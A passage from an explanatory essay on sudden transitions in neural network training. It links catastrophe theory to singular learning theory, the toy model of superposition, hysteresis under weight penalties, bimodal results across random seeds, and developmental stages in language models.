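| u² + v² | 1 | 1/100 |
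| u⁴ + v² | 3/4 | 1/32 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/10 |

In the last row, the loss does not change if u rises and v falls by the same amount. A lower λ means a more degenerate fit. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Murfet explains that λ is half the number of squares where the loss looks like a sum of squares. A direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds a quarter instead of a half. The potential at the tip of the cusp, V = x⁴/4, also rises as the fourth power. Researchers treat λ as a measure of complexity because it counts the directions that the data constrain.

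### A network that learns polygons

The clearest results come from the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a version that compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the six. In each training example, one of the six numbers is between 0 and 1 and the others are zero.

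The network has 18 weights. Twelve of them form six arrows in a plane, one for each input, and the other six are biases, constants added to the outputs. If input i has the value m, output j is

m(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ,

or zero if that is negative. Here Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures how far the two arrows point the same way.

Four arrows of length 1 at right angles reproduce four inputs perfectly but cannot represent the other two. Five arrows in a regular pentagon overlap slightly, so an input at full strength adds 0.42 to each neighbour's output. A bias of −0.28 reduces this error to 0.14. The pentagon thus represents a fifth input, but introduces small errors on all five.

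Chen and colleagues proved that such polygons are equilibria of the loss. They then trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near a square so that jumps would be easy to see. The loss stayed almost level for long periods between drops, and each plateau matched one of the known shapes. The table shows one sequence they observed, with losses calculated from their formula. An output with no working arrow can still reduce the error a little by always giving its input's average value, 1/12.

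| Shape | Inputs with a working arrow | Outputs for the other inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one arrow switched off | 3 | Two at the average, one at zero | 0.153 |
| Square | 4 | One at the average, one at zero | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | 5 | One at zero | 0.069 |
| Pentagon | 5 | One at the average | 0.062 |

The estimated λ rose at each drop in the loss. For the pentagons, the values can be checked by counting the directions that affect the loss and dividing by two. Rotating the whole picture has no effect, which leaves 17 directions that could. In the first pentagon, three of these also have no effect because they belong to the unused arrow and its bias, so λ is 14/2 = 7. Once the sixth output gives the average, those three affect the loss too, and λ is 17/2 = 8.5. For the most degenerate shapes, the estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true λ, so only their order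 is informative.

### Jumping in training and jumping with more data

No control variable changed during these drops, though they look like catastrophes. The training examples and the loss function stayed the same throughout each run, so no hollow vanished. Even in a fixed landscape, a ball that starts close to an unstable equilibrium can linger there and then move quickly.

The cusp shows this when a is fixed at 0 and b at 1, so that x changes at the rate x − x³. Starting from x = 0.001, the state takes 4.6 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 3.0 to reach 0.9. Starting from x = 0.000001, it takes 11.5 units to reach 0.1 and then the same 3.0 to reach 0.9. The closer x starts to 0, the longer the plateau and the more sudden the change looks, although the potential is the same.

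Singular learning theory describes a different kind of jump, in which the amount of data is the control. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the probability of each setting of the weights, given the data seen so far. With n examples, the posterior favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n + c,

where L is the region's loss and c is roughly constant. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity. Accuracy counts for more as n grows, because n grows faster than ln n.

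A hexagon, with an arrow for each of the six inputs, has a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5, compared with 0.069 and 7 for the first pentagon. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when they drew samples from it, the switch came between 600 and 700. If the two shapes are equally probable at 600 examples, then by the formula the pentagon is about six times as probable as the hexagon at 500, and the hexagon about six times as probable as the pentagon at 700. The posterior therefore shifts over a range of n. Its probabilities at a given n do not depend on what came before, so it has no hysteresis and behaves like a system under Maxwell's convention with some noise.

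Training behaves more like a system under the delay rule. With 1,000 examples, the same formula gives odds of more than 1,000 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, yet Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that a barrier may separate the two, or that the move is very improbable at each step.

They also proposed the reverse, that a jump seen in training usually has a matching jump in the posterior. Their analysis supported this for most of the jumps they saw and was inconclusive for two. Later researchers rely on the connection. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for example, treats training as if it were Bayesian learning and predicts from this that a training example's influence peaks at the transitions. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but the missing hexagon shows that the posterior alone cannot predict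 which jumps a training run will make.

### A fold, and a test for hysteresis

The penalty that many researchers add to the loss to discourage large weights is a real control variable. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proved that as this penalty changes, networks with one hidden layer move continuously between learning and not learning, while those with more hidden layers jump from one to the other.

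The simplest case is a network of three layers that only multiply and add. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) shows that under certain conditions its loss splits into a separate potential for each feature of the data. With one constant set to 1, it is

V = x⁶ − 2sx³ + 3px²,

where s is the strength of the feature in the data, p is the penalty and x is the strength of each layer's response, so that x³ is the response of the whole network. The slope of V is 6x(x⁴ − sx + p). One equilibrium is x = 0, where the network ignores the feature. The others satisfy x⁴ − sx + p = 0, and they meet and vanish in a fold where x³ = s/4.

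The equations predict a fold at p = 0.351 for s = 0.8 and at p = 0.411 for s = 0.9. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a network of 170 weights on data with these two features and found the transitions at p = 0.36 and p = 0.42. As with the strut, the predictions involved no later adjustment.

They also trained networks at the same penalty from two different starting points, a test that the models of dogs and riots lacked. A network with random starting weights, trained at a penalty of 0.32, learned both features within about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Another network first settled at a penalty of 0.361, where it lost the weaker feature. After the researchers lowered the penalty to 0.32, this network trained for about 5,500 epochs without the feature before suddenly learning it. Ersoy and Wiesner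 had already reported hysteresis of this kind in *Geometry of Learning* (2025).

The delay occurs because the potential has a minimum at x = 0 for every positive p, so without noise the lost feature would never return. But each training step uses only a small batch of examples, and random differences between batches jolt the weights. Larger steps and smaller batches make these jolts stronger. Ersoy and Wiesner varied the step size over a tenfold range, and the logarithm of the time to escape the minimum fell almost exactly along the straight line that the theory of noisy escape predicts.

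The formula for V implies that learning the weaker feature lowers the penalised loss only when the penalty p is below 0.295. The text gives the penalty as 0.32 throughout, and at that value noise should tend to remove the feature instead of restoring it. The caption to the graph of escapes gives 0.03, which would resolve the inconsistency for that graph. The hysteresis does not depend on which figure is right, because the two routes led to different states at the same penalty, but the estimated height of the barrier might depend on it.

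Ersoy and Wiesner offer this as an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on new ones only much later. The evidence for that is weaker, because they had to put their networks in the trap deliberately, whereas grokking can happen from ordinary random weights. They cite similar transitions in networks with nonlinear neurons, from *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025), but nobody has shown that large language models get trapped this way.

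A fold can also destroy a memory that a network has already learned. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) studies a network of 81 neurons that stores each memory as a stable pattern of activity. As catastrophe theory assumes, the state (the activity) changes quickly and the controls (the weights) change slowly. While the network learned a new set of patterns, the stable state for an old memory merged with an unstable state, and both disappeared between one training step and the next.

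### Steps that overshoot

Besides being noisy, real training differs from a ball rolling downhill because it moves in steps of finite length, which can overshoot. Suppose the loss is kx²/2, where x is a weight, and each step is 0.1 times the slope. If k is 19, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the weight swings from side to side as it settles. If k is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow.

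The critical curvature is 2 divided by the step size, so it is 20 here. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how the curvature of deep networks rises to this value during training and then oscillates around it, while the loss still falls in the long run. During this phase, the weights bounce between the walls of a valley of the loss. Thom's theorem does not cover such cycles, so the paper uses other parts of bifurcation theory.

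Large models usually also train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size. If the slope is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far, whereas Adam may move both about equally, so the path doesn't follow the steepest slope. These complications affect which equilibrium a run reaches and when it leaves, and predicting a jump would require knowing both. They don't move the equilibria themselves, which are still wherever the slope of the loss is zero.

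### Do repeated runs fall into two groups?

Every training run begins with a random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training with many seeds to see whether the results formed one group or two.

In one experiment, small networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, some runs added the longer numbers well and others failed, with few in between. In another experiment, networks learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On new sentences, most of the six-layer networks followed the correct rule and scored close to 100 per cent, while some followed the wrong one and scored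 close to 0.

Training a large language model 80 times would be far too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained model with half a billion weights. They replaced the weights in its last layers with random ones and trained it further on a mix of news articles and multiple-choice questions.

| Share of multiple-choice data | Results of 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most score near 0% |
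| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All at about 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the main difference at 10 per cent is whether a run learned to answer in the required format. Scoring answers only as right or wrong could by itself produce two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the right answer, which can vary continuously. The two groups remained, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001).

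This is better evidence than two humps among Zeeman's dogs. Bold and timid dogs may have different potentials, but these networks share their architecture, data and loss function, so the two groups are different places in one landscape. The distribution of ordinary training loss had only one hump, though. The two groups have about the same loss and differ in what they do on a particular task, so the loss curve would not show which group a run belongs to.

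Their results also explain how a gradual change can look like a threshold. Suppose a successful run scores 90 and a failed one scores 5. If a larger model raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent, the average rises from 39 to 56, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90. A company that trains one model of each size would probably see a jump somewhere, and a different random seed might put it at a different size. The distribution itself changed abruptly in one case. No addition network with fewer than three layers succeeded, and at three layers a successful group appeared at once. Layers come in whole numbers, so an experimenter cannot approach that threshold gradually.

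### From small transformers to a billion weights

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* used changes in λ to divide the training of small transformers, the architecture behind language models, into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages in a small language model. The model first learns common pairs of words or word fragments, then longer and more scattered patterns. It then develops components that look back at the previous item, followed by induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current item and predict what followed it. The fifth stage has no known explanation.

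Murfet, who worked on that study, said in 2024 that such models had about three million weights and that the stages would hardly have been visible from the loss curve alone. He said it was unclear whether the transitions the theory describes matter in very large models.

Researchers have since studied much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) found that estimates of λ closely track how far one can compress the models in Pythia, a public family of language models. This suggests that the estimates measure something real about a trained model, but compression does not show when a skill forms.

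Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested that more directly by studying how a Pythia model with a billion weights learns to close nested brackets. They identified which components close the brackets by disabling parts of the network and watching its predictions. They then measured the shape of the loss around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

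The model learned the skill gradually and only partly, and by the end it chose the right closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time. As a component's effect on the predictions grew, the loss around it tended to become steeper, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A measure closer to λ was more specific to each component, but it did not track the growth of components already in the circuit.

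Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ, which samples weights near the trained ones. In a model this large, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size, which changed the predictions. With settings tight enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the assumptions built into the sampling. Earlier estimates for large models may therefore describe a wide region around the trained weights rather than the best fit itself.

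Other studies find stages without using λ. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed models with 1 to 32 billion weights as they learned to make comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger area. In one phase, a model relies on how often each name appears in text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found a similar order of phases across many models and several seeds. But phases can follow a consistent order without sudden jumps between them. The Pythia records in that study skip from step 64,000 to step 128,000, so a change between those steps would look the same whether it took a hundred steps or sixty thousand.

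### When a circuit jumps but the ability does not

A sudden change in one part of a network may barely affect its overall performance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of induction heads in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. In the models they discuss, these heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or word fragments) into training. The models' ability to use earlier text improves sharply in the same period, but the overall loss shows only a small bump. If a model learns 1,000 equally useful skills suddenly but at different times, each jump accounts for at most a tenth of a per cent of the total improvement.

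Gradual changes inside a network can also produce a sharp change in its output. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly develop induction-like behaviour, and their small contributions add up to such a change. The scoring method can also make improvement look more sudden. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 to 98 per cent raises the score from 11 to 35 to 82 per cent.

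Whether a test score jumps or changes smoothly is therefore only weak evidence of whether the network changed suddenly inside. The best evidence linking the two comes from experiments that change how a circuit forms. When researchers altered transformers so that induction could work within a single layer, one-layer models gained an ability to use earlier text that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. This shows that the circuit causes the ability, but not that the circuit forms through a fold.

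No one has yet used λ to predict a transition. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events after training had finished. Jones had at least identified the folds in his budworm model before he compared it with a simulated outbreak.

### Zeeman's five signs in neural networks

Researchers have found some evidence for each of Zeeman's signs, but from different networks.

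| Sign | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps | Polygons in the toy model, induction heads in transformers | Jumps can occur in a fixed landscape |
| Bimodality | Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs | The language model was only partly retrained |
| Inaccessible middle | Few of the six-layer grammar networks mix the two rules | Nobody has tried to hold a network there |
| Divergence | Copies of one half-trained network can end in different hollows | No known splitting factor |
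| Hysteresis | Ersoy and Wiesner's two routes to one penalty | Only in very small networks |

The evidence for divergence comes from experiments that copy a network partway through training and continue training each copy on different random batches. Barez and colleagues report that copies made early may settle in different hollows, while copies made later usually end in the same one. The early copies can thus diverge from an identical start, as in Zeeman's description. But he got divergence by slowly raising a splitting factor, and in these experiments the only known change is how long the network has trained.

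Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of hysteresis in a large language model. Zhao and colleagues' grammar task would be a good place to start, because the share of sentences that favour the correct rule can serve as the control. An experimenter could raise that share gradually, lower it again, and check whether the network changes rules at the same point in both directions. The size of the training updates would have to stay constant. It normally shrinks towards zero, and a network whose weights have almost stopped changing would seem to have hysteresis even without a fold. If there is hysteresis, restoring the data mixture that preceded an unwanted behaviour would not be enough to remove it.
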